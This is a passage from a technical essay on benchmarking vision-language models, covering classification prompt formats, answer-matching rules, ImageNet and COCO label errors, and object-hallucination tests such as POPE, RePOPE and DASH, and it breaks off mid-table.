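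In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the order of the labels had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 61.2% on ImageNet with the labels in the dataset's own order and 60.6% with them shuffled. Weaker models were more sensitive. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, shuffling reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 62.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 53.8% to 22.3% for BLIP-2, an older model.

Testers often put several images into one prompt to save money. Kisel and colleagues compared one image per prompt with ten, using the closed-list form. With ten images, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL stayed within one percentage point of their single-image accuracy, but LLaVA-OneVision fell from 42.6% to 27.2%. They therefore tested LLaVA-OneVision with one image per prompt, because using ten would have put it at a disadvantage that has little to do with its ability to recognise objects.

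Accuracy also depends on which images share a prompt. When all ten came from the same class, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.0% and GPT-4o's from 75.8% to 86.0%. The models tended to give every image in the group the same label, so identifying one correctly could make the other nine labels correct too. Image folders are often sorted by class, so a tester who forgets to shuffle them can inflate the measured accuracy by accident.

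Asking for a class number instead of a name prevents out-of-list answers for most models, but it can also lower accuracy. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-list answers fell from 168 to zero, but its accuracy fell from 42.6% to 7.7%. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.0%, and GPT-4o's fell by four points. The model has to find the right number among 1,000 as well as recognise the object. Because a wrong number can still be on the list, an out-of-list rate of zero doesn't show that the answers are correct.

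Small changes in the formatting of answer options can change how models rank. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five multiple-choice datasets in 48 layouts, which differed only in the option markers (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation next to them and the separators between options. They rotated the options to keep their order from affecting the result. On A-OKVQA, which asks general-knowledge questions about photographs, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-last place to first between two layouts, a difference of nearly 50 points.

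One cause is the way software splits text into tokens. Some models receive "(A)" as the two tokens "(A" and ")", so the plain "A" that they are supposed to produce never appears in the prompt. Layouts with this problem lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score by about 31 points and LLaVA-1.5's by about 43, but did not lower the scores of Qwen2.5-VL or Phi-4. The widely used MMMU and MMMU-Pro benchmarks have the "(A)" layout. Newer proprietary models are less sensitive to layout, but it still affects them. GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy on V*Bench, a test of visual detail, ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% over the 48 layouts.

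The last choice is how the software picks each token. It can always take the most probable one or draw at random, in which case a higher temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared three models on a closed list of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with one answer per image. Llama-4-Scout always took the most probable token, Gemini-2.0-Flash drew at a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-4o ran on its default settings. Some of the difference between their scores may therefore come from these settings.

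Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the randomness. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on the same 625 images at temperature zero and got an average of 74.69%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 points. The three open models they tested gave identical results every time.

This interval covers only the variation between runs on the same images. If we treat the 625 images as a random sample, a different sample could easily move the score by about 3.4 points in either direction. A gap of one or two points between models on a set of this size is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the tester compares their results image by image.

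### Multiple choice against yes-or-no

Some tests of hallucination replace the label with a yes-or-no question about a single claim. Wang and colleagues put both kinds of question to the same models, using photographs of people handling objects. A yes-or-no question might be "Is someone eating a pizza?" The multiple-choice version asked the model to complete "Someone is ___ a pizza" with one of four verbs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

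| Model | Yes-or-no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 80.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 72.5 | 13.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.5 | 57.4 |

InstructBLIP seems to perform adequately in one column and very poorly in the other, while Qwen2-VL moves from third place to first. Neither column measures hallucination alone, and their baselines are very different.

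The multiple-choice scores come from circular evaluation, in which the tester asks each question several times with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options and four rotations, random guessing would score about 0.4%, and a model that always answers "A" would score zero. InstructBLIP's 13.5% may therefore be due as much to trouble with option letters as to trouble with verbs.

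The yes-or-no scores make the models look better than they are. The published precision and recall imply that "yes" was the right answer to only about a third of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 66%. InstructBLIP scored just six points higher than that, and LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 scored lower because they answered "yes" far too often.

### Which form for which purpose

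A closed-list test suits a model that will sort pictures into fixed categories. The test should use the same categories, prompt and number of images per request as the finished system. If there are hundreds of categories, an open-answer test is also worth trying, because models like LLaVA-OneVision may do better without the list.

A comparison with CLIP also requires giving both models the full list. If the list is too long for one of them, the tester can shorten it for both, but the result then applies only to the shorter list.

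Multiple choice is best for checking a particular distinction, such as that between an edible mushroom and its poisonous lookalike. The distractors should be classes that the model is likely to confuse with the correct one. A conventional classifier's errors are a reasonable source of distractors, but Kisel and colleagues found that vision-language models fail on rather different classes and images, so the errors of similar models in a closed-list run may be a better source. The tester should shuffle the options and try more than one layout. Running the test without the images shows how often the model can pick the correct answer from the options alone.

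To find out what a model will tell people who ask about their own photographs, the tester has to ask questions without listing possible answers. Multiple-choice results are an unreliable substitute. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked their models with and without answer options and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 on V*Bench but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA.

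## Matching free-text answers to labels, and checking the labels

A vision-language model that writes "sofa" for a picture labelled "couch" has recognised the object. Whether it gets the point depends on answer matching, the rule that turns a free-text answer into a verdict. Testers mostly use one of five rules:

| Rule | Extra computing per answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | almost none | counts synonyms as wrong |
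| Label contained in the answer | almost none | counts a recited list as right |
| Language model as judge | one call to another model | often counts very vague answers as right |
| Nearest label by text embedding | one pass through a text encoder | gives even nonsense a label |
| Probability of every label | one run of the tested model per label | hides what the model would have written |

### Comparing the words

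Exact match lowercases the answer and the label and gives a point only if they are identical. Kisel and colleagues score their basic closed-list test this way. This is reasonable because the model can copy the name from the prompt, but the rule is very strict when the prompt has no list.

In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) studied how exact match scores visual question answering, where models answer free-form questions about pictures. They hand-sorted 400 answers that at least four out of five people had accepted but that matched few or none of the reference answers. In 34% of cases the question had several good answers, as when someone asks what a skier's sticks are for. In 28% the answer was more or less detailed than the reference ("on the right" instead of "right"), and in 21% it was a synonym. About 6% differed only in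 grammatical form or formatting, such as "rectangle" and "rectangular". In 8% people had accepted a wrong answer that exact match correctly rejected. The groups overlap, and because the sample contains only rejected answers, it can't show how often exact match makes such mistakes.

A more lenient rule marks an answer correct if it contains the label. Zhang and colleagues used it for all their main results. Under this rule, "The object in the image is a deer" passes, but so does "trash can" when the label is "can", and "labrador" still fails when the label is "labrador dog". LENS's list of eight CIFAR-10 labels would be marked correct for images from eight of the ten classes.

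Zhang and colleagues checked how much synonyms mattered by accepting any of ImageNet's official alternative names, such as "crampfish" for "electric ray". Their ten models' scores rose by only 1.7 to 3.3 points, so missing synonyms explain little of the gap they reported between these models and CLIP. However, accepting official synonyms doesn't help a model that gives a shorter or vaguer name than the label.

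### A language model as judge

The GPT-3.5 judge in the EMT test uses only the label and the answer. Mañas and colleagues gave their judge the question, the reference answers and eight worked examples, and required it to explain its reasoning before rating the answer from 1 to 3.

They compared this method with human verdicts on about 22,000 answers, each judged by five people. It agreed with people better than exact match did, with any of three language models as the judge. Measures based on the similarity of text embeddings did worse than exact match, partly because they barely separate sentences such as "there is a dog" and "there is no dog". The human verdicts are also imperfect. The five people's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

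A judge model requires one call per answer, and its verdicts can be inconsistent. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, a small judge, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, treated two true but overly general answers differently, accepting "food" for a Caesar salad but rejecting "handheld device" for a cellphone.

### The nearest label

A text encoder turns the answer and every class name into vectors, and the program picks the class whose vector is closest to that of the answer. In the version that Zhai and colleagues tried, the encoder was CLIP's, and the chosen label was the i that minimises

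‖e(i) − e(y)‖

where e(i) is the vector of label i and e(y) that of the answer. The tester computes the label vectors once, so each further answer is cheap to match. The method can connect "sofa" with "couch" without a list of synonyms. But it has no option for "none of these". A refusal or a recited list also has a nearest label, and sometimes that label happens to be correct.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. Kisel and colleagues matched the same open answers with three encoders, using each with bare class names and with templates. Templates put the name into several phrases, such as "a photo of a cat", and average the vectors. Qwen3-VL's accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% across these settings. With SigLIP 2's encoder and bare names, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision scored 59.3% and 59.4%. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B and templates, Qwen3-VL led by almost seven points.

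For their main results, Kisel and colleagues gave each model the encoder that produced its highest score. This favours all the models a little but Qwen3-VL most, since its best encoder, which comes from the same developer, gives it a score 2.9 points higher than the next best. For the other models, the top two encoders differ by less than 1.5 points. A fairer comparison would use one encoder, chosen in advance, for every model.

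### The same model under two rules

Zhai and colleagues scored two sizes of the original LLaVA both with the GPT-3.5 judge and with CLIP's text embeddings. These are the percentages of answers counted as correct:

| Model and rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, judge | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, embeddings | 46.1 | 68.1 | 44.9 | 28.4 |
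| LLaVA-13B, judge | 53.8 | 67.7 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| LLaVA-13B, embeddings | 40.7 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 34.3 |

On miniImagenet, the smaller model's score doubles under the embedding rule, although the model is the same. Chance explains very little of this. The judge, GPT-3.5, rejected 86% of the model's answers, and assigning each of those to one of the 100 classes at random would have added less than one point. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, the same calculation gives about four points, but the score rises by eleven. Most of the extra points must come from answers that were related to the right label but that GPT-3.5 rejected. Some were probably too vague, and others named the object in a sentence that made no sense as an answer.

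The result is reversed on MNIST, and Zhai and colleagues don't explain why. After they trained LLaVA-7B's connector on MNIST, which taught it to answer in one fixed pattern, both rules gave 98.0%, so the encoder can separate the digits when the wording is uniform. A likely explanation is that, before that training, the model's varied phrasing changed the vector more than the digit did, and the encoder-based rule missed answers that GPT-3.5 could read easily. GPT-3.5 may also have been too generous. Someone would have to read a sample of the answers to find out.

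The two rules can give very different scores. The version of LLaVA-7B trained on MNIST scored 9.3% on CIFAR-10 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 80.9% with embeddings. Training on digits had nearly destroyed the model's ability to classify photographs by the first measure, but improved it by the second. Another version, trained on the same digits with LoRA, answered one picture with "The airplane is 8." GPT-3.5 marked this wrong because it isn't a classification, while the embedding rule matched it to "airplane".

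Both verdicts are defensible, because the judge's low score shows that a user would get useless replies, while the embedding score suggests that the model still largely distinguishes the ten classes. Zhai and colleagues recommend neither rule in general. A tester needs both to find out whether a model has lost the ability to recognise the classes or has only stopped giving useful replies.

### Returning stray answers to the list

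Embedding matching can also handle answers that fall outside the list in a closed-list test. Kisel and colleagues replaced each such answer with the listed name nearest to it in embedding space. This raised accuracy against the original ImageNet labels by 9.3 points for LLaVA-OneVision, 2.9 for Qwen3-VL, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 0.2 for InternVL3.5.

The gain from matching depends mainly on how often a model gives an answer that is not on the list, so the strict rule distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts most individual scores. LLaVA-OneVision scores 20.7 points below InternVL3.5 under the strict rule, and matching each off-list answer to the nearest name reduces the gap to 11.7 points. Most off-list answers are still wrong after matching, since the nearest name is correct for only about a third of those from Qwen3-VL.

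The repaired score is relevant if the finished system will include the same repair step, and the strict score is relevant if another program will read the answers directly. The tester should count refusals before the repair, because the repair replaces answers such as "I don't know" with a class name.

### Scoring every label by its probability

Under the last rule, the tester computes the model's probability of replying with each class name and takes the most probable name, instead of using the model's written answer. Every answer is therefore on the list of classes. Zhang and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5 and the older BLIP-2, without listing the classes in the prompt.

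A class name can be several tokens long, so the tester has to combine the scores of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried both adding and averaging the scores. Adding tends to penalise long names, since each further token lowers the total. Averaging tends to favour them, because the end of a long name is easy to predict from its beginning. For BLIP-2 on Stanford Cars, adding gave 48.8% accuracy and averaging gave 1.2%.

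A second difficulty is that some names are common in text and get a high probability whatever the picture shows. Guidance corrects for this by also scoring the name without the picture:

score(c) = t · p(c | x, q) + (1 − t) · p(c | q)

Here c is the class name, x the picture, q the question and t a number the tester chooses. If t is above 1, the second term is negative, so a name scores lower if it is likely without the picture.

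| Accuracy (%) | Written answer | Averaged | Averaged, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | 22.8 | 35.3 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Stanford Cars | 0.0 | 18.2 | 48.8 |
| BLIP-2, ImageNet | 25.3 | 5.1 | 38.7 |
| BLIP-2, Stanford Cars | 0.0 | 1.2 | 69.2 |

LLaVA-1.5's written answers never contained a complete car label, yet the right label came out on top for almost half of the cars once the tester scored all 196. The zero in the first column mostly reflects how the model words its answers. On ImageNet, guidance more than doubles the score, but CLIP reached 74.8% on the same dataset. Neither out-of-list answers nor poor matching can explain the remaining 27 points, since this method rules out both. (It may still undervalue a class whose official name is an unusual one.)

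With 1,000 classes, the method takes about 1,000 times as long per picture as a written answer, so Zhang and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 pictures per dataset. This gives the ImageNet figure a margin of error of about three points. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models. And it measures which label the model would choose if it had to pick one, which may be quite different from the answer a user would read.

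### Right but too general

Zhai and colleagues found it hard to decide whether "dog" should count as correct for an African hunting dog. None of the five rules records that the answer is true but vague. Exact match and the containment rule mark it wrong. A judge may accept or reject it, depending on its prompt. The nearest-label rule has to pick one of miniImagenet's several dog classes from the word "dog" alone, so the result is nearly random. Probability scoring would never show that the model would have answered "dog".

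*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* gets closer by scoring each answer in four ways. *Text inclusion* is the containment rule, and *Llama inclusion* is the verdict of the small Llama judge. *Semantic similarity* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the label. *Concept similarity* splits the answer into parts and keeps the best match:

max over parts p of the answer: cos(g(p), g(y))

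where g is the text encoder and y the label. An answer such as "a photo of an elephant in the room" thus gets full credit for "elephant". Unlike nearest-label matching, the two similarity scores never compare the answer with the other classes, so they are not accuracies.

These are some of the paper's averages for photographs of cars and aircraft, with labels that give the exact model:

| Model | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
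|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 36.0 | 49.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision ranks first of the 13 models by the judge's verdicts and last by concept similarity. Generic answers such as "car" would produce this pattern, because the judge can accept "car" for any car, but its similarity to the name of a particular one is low. The paper therefore uses both measures to sort answers. An answer the judge accepts is classed as correct and specific if its concept similarity is at least 0.6, and as correct but generic if it is lower. The same threshold divides the wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that 0.6 is arbitrary, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact share of answers in each category.

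The wording of the question also affects how vague the answers are. Replacing "What type of object is in this image?" with a question about the type of flower, car or pet turned an average of 12.5% of answers from generic into specific ones. This takes no extra work and is often realistic, since people who photograph a flower usually know that it is a flower. Adding "Be specific" made all the models worse on average. Angheben and colleagues got better results from the same words with the newer Qwen2.5-VL, which gave far fewer generic answers but a few more wrong ones. The two studies used different models and different judges, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

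Angheben and colleagues turn their judge's six grades, from wrong to more specific than the label, into two scores. Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong. Specificity is the average grade of those answers, where a refusal counts as 1/4, a generic answer as 2/4, a less specific one as 3/4, and a specific or more specific one as 1. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

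Vague answers can still get a fairly high overall score. A program that answered "car" to every car and "aircraft" to every aircraft would have a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, for an overall score of 0.67. On these pictures, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gets 0.69 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 gets 0.59. It is safer to read correctness and specificity separately, along with the share of refusals, because a refusal also counts as "not wrong".

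The older kind of judge can miss an improvement in specificity altogether. After training on bird photographs, Qwen2.5-VL gave few generic answers for cars and aircraft, but its wrong answers rose by 6.4 points. Angheben and colleagues scored the model before and after this training with the four older measures. Text inclusion rose from 16.4 to 24.9, but Llama inclusion, the judge's score, fell from 70.4 to 63.8. That fall roughly matches the rise in wrong answers, so the score did not reflect how much more informative the answers had become.

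### Checking the labels

Labels can be wrong or incomplete, so even a perfect matching rule can misjudge an answer. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* used RAM++, a program that lists the things visible in a picture, to recheck answers that had been marked wrong. Depending on the model, 30% to 60% of them closely matched something on RAM++'s list. RAM++ also makes mistakes, so these figures only roughly indicate how often a model names a visible object other than the one the annotator labelled.

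Kisel and colleagues instead had human annotators mark every ImageNet object they could see in the 31,250 pictures. The annotators found one valid label for 57.8% of the pictures, several for 37.9% and none for 4.3%. The original label was not among the valid ones for 13.8% of the pictures, including the 4.3% with no valid label.

Some ImageNet classes are themselves faulty. For example, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. "Sunglass" was supposed to mean a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but both classes contain pictures of sunglasses. Kisel and colleagues treat such pairs as interchangeable, whichever set of labels they use. With the new labels, an answer counts as correct if it matches any object marked in the picture, and any answer counts as correct if the picture has no valid label.

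The table compares scores under both sets of labels. For each vision-language model, it shows the better of its results on the open-answer test and the repaired closed-list test. The last two columns are calculated from the published overlap between the two sets of correct answers.

| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Correct only under original | Correct only under new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
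| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | 1.3 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 70.6 | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 76.7 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.3 | 86.8 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

The vision-language models gain between 6.0 and 10.8 points. Among the conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 hardly change, and EfficientNetV2 gains 1.3 points. EVA-02 loses nearly six points that it had earned by giving original labels that the annotators rejected, but a gain of similar size offsets the loss. The training pictures got their labels in much the same way as the test pictures, so a classifier trained on them can learn the labelling mistakes and then get credit for repeating them. On pictures where the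 annotators replaced the original label with a single different one, EVA-02 is correct only 26.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% for InternVL3.5.

Faulty labels account for between 22% and 41% of the errors GPT-4o appeared to make on these classes under the original labels. The higher figure includes all 9.6 points in the last column. The lower figure excludes up to 4.3 points that may come from pictures with no valid label, where every answer now counts as correct. For PaliGemma 2, which makes many more errors of its own, the share is at most 19%.

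Poor labels also produce some of the out-of-list answers. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 3.4% of the pictures with one object and a correct original label, but for 16.4% of the pictures with no valid label. For Qwen3-VL the figures are 8.7% and 24.2%. When nothing on the list fits the picture, an out-of-list answer may be the most accurate one, though it would count as a hallucination in papers that equate the two.

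Better labels narrow the gap between instruction-tuned vision-language models and other kinds of models. Qwen3-VL trails SigLIP 2 by 14.6 points under the original labels and 10.2 under the new ones. GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 to 7.7 points. These results support the view of Kisel and colleagues that much of the reported weakness comes from the tests, but a real difference remains.

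### How far to trust the new labels

The annotators also made many mistakes. In a second round, Kisel and colleagues had them recheck the pictures whose original label they had replaced. The annotators saw the original label, the new one, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer in random order, without being told where each came from. GPT-4o disagreed with the new label on about 990 of the pictures that had been given a single new label. For half of these, the annotators decided that their first correction had been completely wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on all the pictures with a single replaced label rose from 34% to 55%. The scores in the table above use the first-round labels, so the figures for replaced labels are especially uncertain.

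The procedure may also favour models that tend to give the same answers as the models that supplied suggestions, because annotators who are unsure may settle for a plausible suggestion. In the first round, the annotation tool showed the 20 classes that a model rated most likely, to remind annotators of names they might forget. In the second, the suggestions included GPT-4o's answer. Hiding the sources of the suggestions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

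The rule for pictures with several objects is also lenient. The prompt asks for the main object, but a model gets the point for naming anything the annotators marked, including a mountain behind a bridge. The rule for pictures with no valid label matters less for the ranking. Leaving those pictures out changes GPT-4o's new score to 81.6% and EVA-02's to 89.6%, still a gap of eight points.

The 625 classes include dogs but leave out most wild animals. Kisel and colleagues tested the models on 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. The original labels were right for only 70% of them. Almost all the pictures in the class "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, overtaking EVA-02's, which rose from 73.6% to 80.5%. These four classes were already notorious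 for bad labels, so they can't represent all the missing animals, but they suggest that the labels in the full ImageNet are no more accurate than the original labels in the part that Kisel and colleagues relabelled.

Few testers can relabel 31,250 pictures. It takes less work to recheck only the pictures where a model and the label disagree, which is where GPT-4o helped the annotators most. But this method alone can only turn errors into correct answers, so it inflates the model's score. The tester should also recheck a random sample of the pictures where the two agree, because a model can repeat a wrong label, as EVA-02 does.

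## Testing with yes-or-no questions about objects

A tester can avoid most of the trouble with answer matching by asking about one object at a time, as in "Is there a dog in the image?" The only valid answers are yes and no, and a yes about an object that isn't there is a hallucination by almost any definition. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation).

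### How POPE works

The photographs come from COCO, a dataset whose annotators marked every object belonging to 80 everyday classes. Li and colleagues drew 500 images at random from those with several marked objects and wrote six questions about each. Three questions ask about objects that the annotators marked, so the right answer is yes. The other three ask about classes that they did not mark. POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose these absent objects:

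- **random**: any three absent classes;
- **popular**: the three absent classes that are most common in the dataset;
- **adversarial**: the three absent classes that most often appear together with the objects in the picture.

If an image shows a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, the adversarial version would probably ask about a mouse. Each version has 3,000 questions. Some papers, such as *Mask What Matters* (2026), also build questions from two other image datasets, for a total of 27,000. A "POPE score" means little unless the paper names the dataset and the version.

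The first instruction-tuned models did very badly. On the adversarial version, LLaVA answered yes to 99.1% of the questions and MultiModal-GPT to all of them, so their accuracy was about 50%. InstructBLIP was the best of the five models, with 88.7% accuracy on the random version and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers agreed with their captions. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445 and mentioned five. So a no is good evidence that the model won't mention the object unprompted. The check is less informative about yes answers, because a model can affirm an object when asked and still leave it out of a caption.

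Yes-or-no questions don't eliminate format failures. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) got valid replies from GPT-4o-mini for only 77.5% of POPE. Testers should report the share of invalid replies separately, because counting them as "no" would make the model look more cautious than it is.

### Which number measures hallucination

A yes-or-no test produces four counts. A true positive (TP) is a yes about a present object, and a false positive (FP) is a yes about an absent one. A true negative (TN) is a no about an absent object, and a false negative (FN) is a no about a present one. The usual measures combine these counts:

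| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all questions | share of answers that are right |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of yes answers that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of present objects that the model affirms |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Yes ratio | (TP + FP) / all questions | share of questions that the model answers with yes |
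| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of absent objects that the model affirms |

Some papers give the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Li and colleagues describe precision as the accuracy on yes questions and recall as the accuracy on no questions, but their published figures follow the standard formulas above.

POPE's main score is F1, and it can hide very large differences. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, published the counts for 17 models. These are two of them on the adversarial version, with the original labels:

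| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,402 | 1,195 |
| False positives | 361 | 64 |
| True negatives | 1,139 | 1,436 |
| False negatives | 98 | 305 |
| Precision | 79.5% | 94.9% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| F1 | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Yes ratio | 58.8% | 42.0% |
| False positive rate | 24.1% | 4.3% |

InternVL2.5-26B answers yes about absent objects more than five times as often as PaliGemma2-3B, yet their F1 scores are less than a point apart. F1 penalises false positives and false negatives equally, so InternVL2.5-26B nearly makes up for 297 extra false positives by missing 207 fewer objects. F1 also ignores true negatives, so a program that always answers yes scores 66.7% on POPE, while one that always answers no scores zero.

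Hallucination is best reported as the false positive rate, together with recall, because a program that always answers "no" has a false positive rate of zero but misses every object that is present. A wrong "no" also contradicts the image, but the model has overlooked an object rather than invented one, so it makes sense to report the two errors separately.

Many papers don't publish the false positive rate. If half of the questions have the answer yes, as in POPE, the reader can calculate it:

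false positive rate = yes ratio − accuracy + 50%

This gives 58.8 − 84.7 + 50 = 24.1% for InternVL2.5-26B. It gives 16.5% on the random version and 44.6% on the adversarial version for InstructBLIP in 2023.

The weakness of F1 also undermines the original paper's claim that POPE is stable under rewording. Li and colleagues based this claim on LLaVA's F1, which stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four versions of the question. But LLaVA answered yes to nearly everything, and a model that does so will score about 66.7% however the question is worded.

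### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE relies on COCO's labels, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck the questions for all 500 images and agree on an answer. Of the questions labelled "yes" in POPE, 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no".

The wrong "yes" labels mostly involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle" or parsley labelled "broccoli". The wrong "no" labels mostly involve things that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass. Many ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and called the result RePOPE.

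The new labels changed the ranking considerably. These are mean F1 scores over the three versions, with each model's rank among the 17 in brackets:

| Model | POPE | RePOPE |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

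Under the old labels, calling the scooter a motorcycle counted as correct and answering no counted as an error. Most of the wrong labels were like this, so they favoured models that readily answer yes. With the new labels, PaliGemma2-3B's apparent misses on the adversarial version fall from 305 to 122, and its F1 lead over InternVL2.5-26B grows from 0.7 to 4.5 points.

The false positive rates of the two models barely change, from 24.1% to 21.2% and from 4.3% to 3.8%. This is another reason to prefer that measure, although wrong labels affect it too. Augustin and colleagues looked at 137 POPE questions where the original PaliGemma had apparently affirmed an absent object. The object was present in 25.5% of these cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so nearly half of the model's apparent hallucinations were labelling problems. But wrong yes labels had hidden other false positives, and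 PaliGemma's average false positive count per version rises from 46 to 53 under RePOPE.

The random version can no longer measure much, because an object class drawn at random usually has nothing to do with the scene and good models rarely say yes to it. Under the old labels, PaliGemma2-3B said yes to 10 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects, and InternVL2.5-78B said yes to 12. Under the new labels the counts are 29 and 33, and nearly all the additional cases must come from questions that POPE had wrongly labelled yes. The labelling errors are therefore larger than the effect the test is supposed to measure.

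F1 on the random version mainly reflects recall because there are so few false positives. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, a variant of InternVL2.5-26B, ranks third on that version under the old labels. On the adversarial version, it answers yes for a third of the absent objects and ranks last.

Researchers have begun to adopt the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters*, for example, uses them for the COCO part of POPE, so its scores can't be compared directly with older ones. But Neuhaus and Hein point out that better labels don't make the questions much harder. Many models get more than 90% of both the yes and the no questions right, and measuring further progress requires harder images.

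### DASH: searching for images that mislead

DASH finds such images automatically. It looks for real photographs that make a model answer yes to a question like "Can you see a leopard in this image?" although there is no leopard. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model Llama 3.1-70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object but don't contain it.
2. An image generator turns each description into a picture and adjusts it until the tested model is likely to say yes while a separate object detector finds nothing.
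3. For each picture, a search program retrieves the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. DASH keeps those that the model gets wrong and in which the detector doesn't find the object.
4. For each remaining image, the program retrieves 50 more that resemble it, to check whether the mistake is systematic. DASH then groups the images that fool the model.

In the second step, the generator minimises

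−log p(yes | x, q) − log(1 − d(x))

where x is the generated picture, q the question, p the tested model's probability of answering yes, and d(x) the detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term is small if the model is likely to say yes, and the second is small if the detector sees no such object. A simpler variant skips this step and searches with the written descriptions.

Augustin and colleagues ran both variants on PaliGemma and two LLaVA-NeXT models for 380 objects, and found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 groups. Some of the mistakes are understandable. PaliGemma reports a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Others are strange, such as leopards in pictures of beads. (Beads with a leopard pattern exist, which may be the connection, but the ones in the pictures don't have it.)

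The detector sometimes overlooks an object, so Augustin and colleagues manually checked ten of PaliGemma's images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of these images, and its presence was unclear in 7.8%. Both shares are much lower than among PaliGemma's false positives on POPE.

DASH-B is a fixed benchmark made from these images. It covers 70 objects, with about 1,300 images that don't contain the object and as many that do. Two people checked the images without the object. To reduce the influence of quirks in the three source models, Augustin and colleagues used only images without the object that also fooled Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B. These two models therefore get every question wrong when the correct answer is no, so DASH-B can't be used to rank them.

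The table sets the results beside the false positive rates on POPE's adversarial version, calculated from the counts with the original labels.

| Model | False positive rate, POPE adversarial | False positive rate, DASH-B | Recall, DASH-B |
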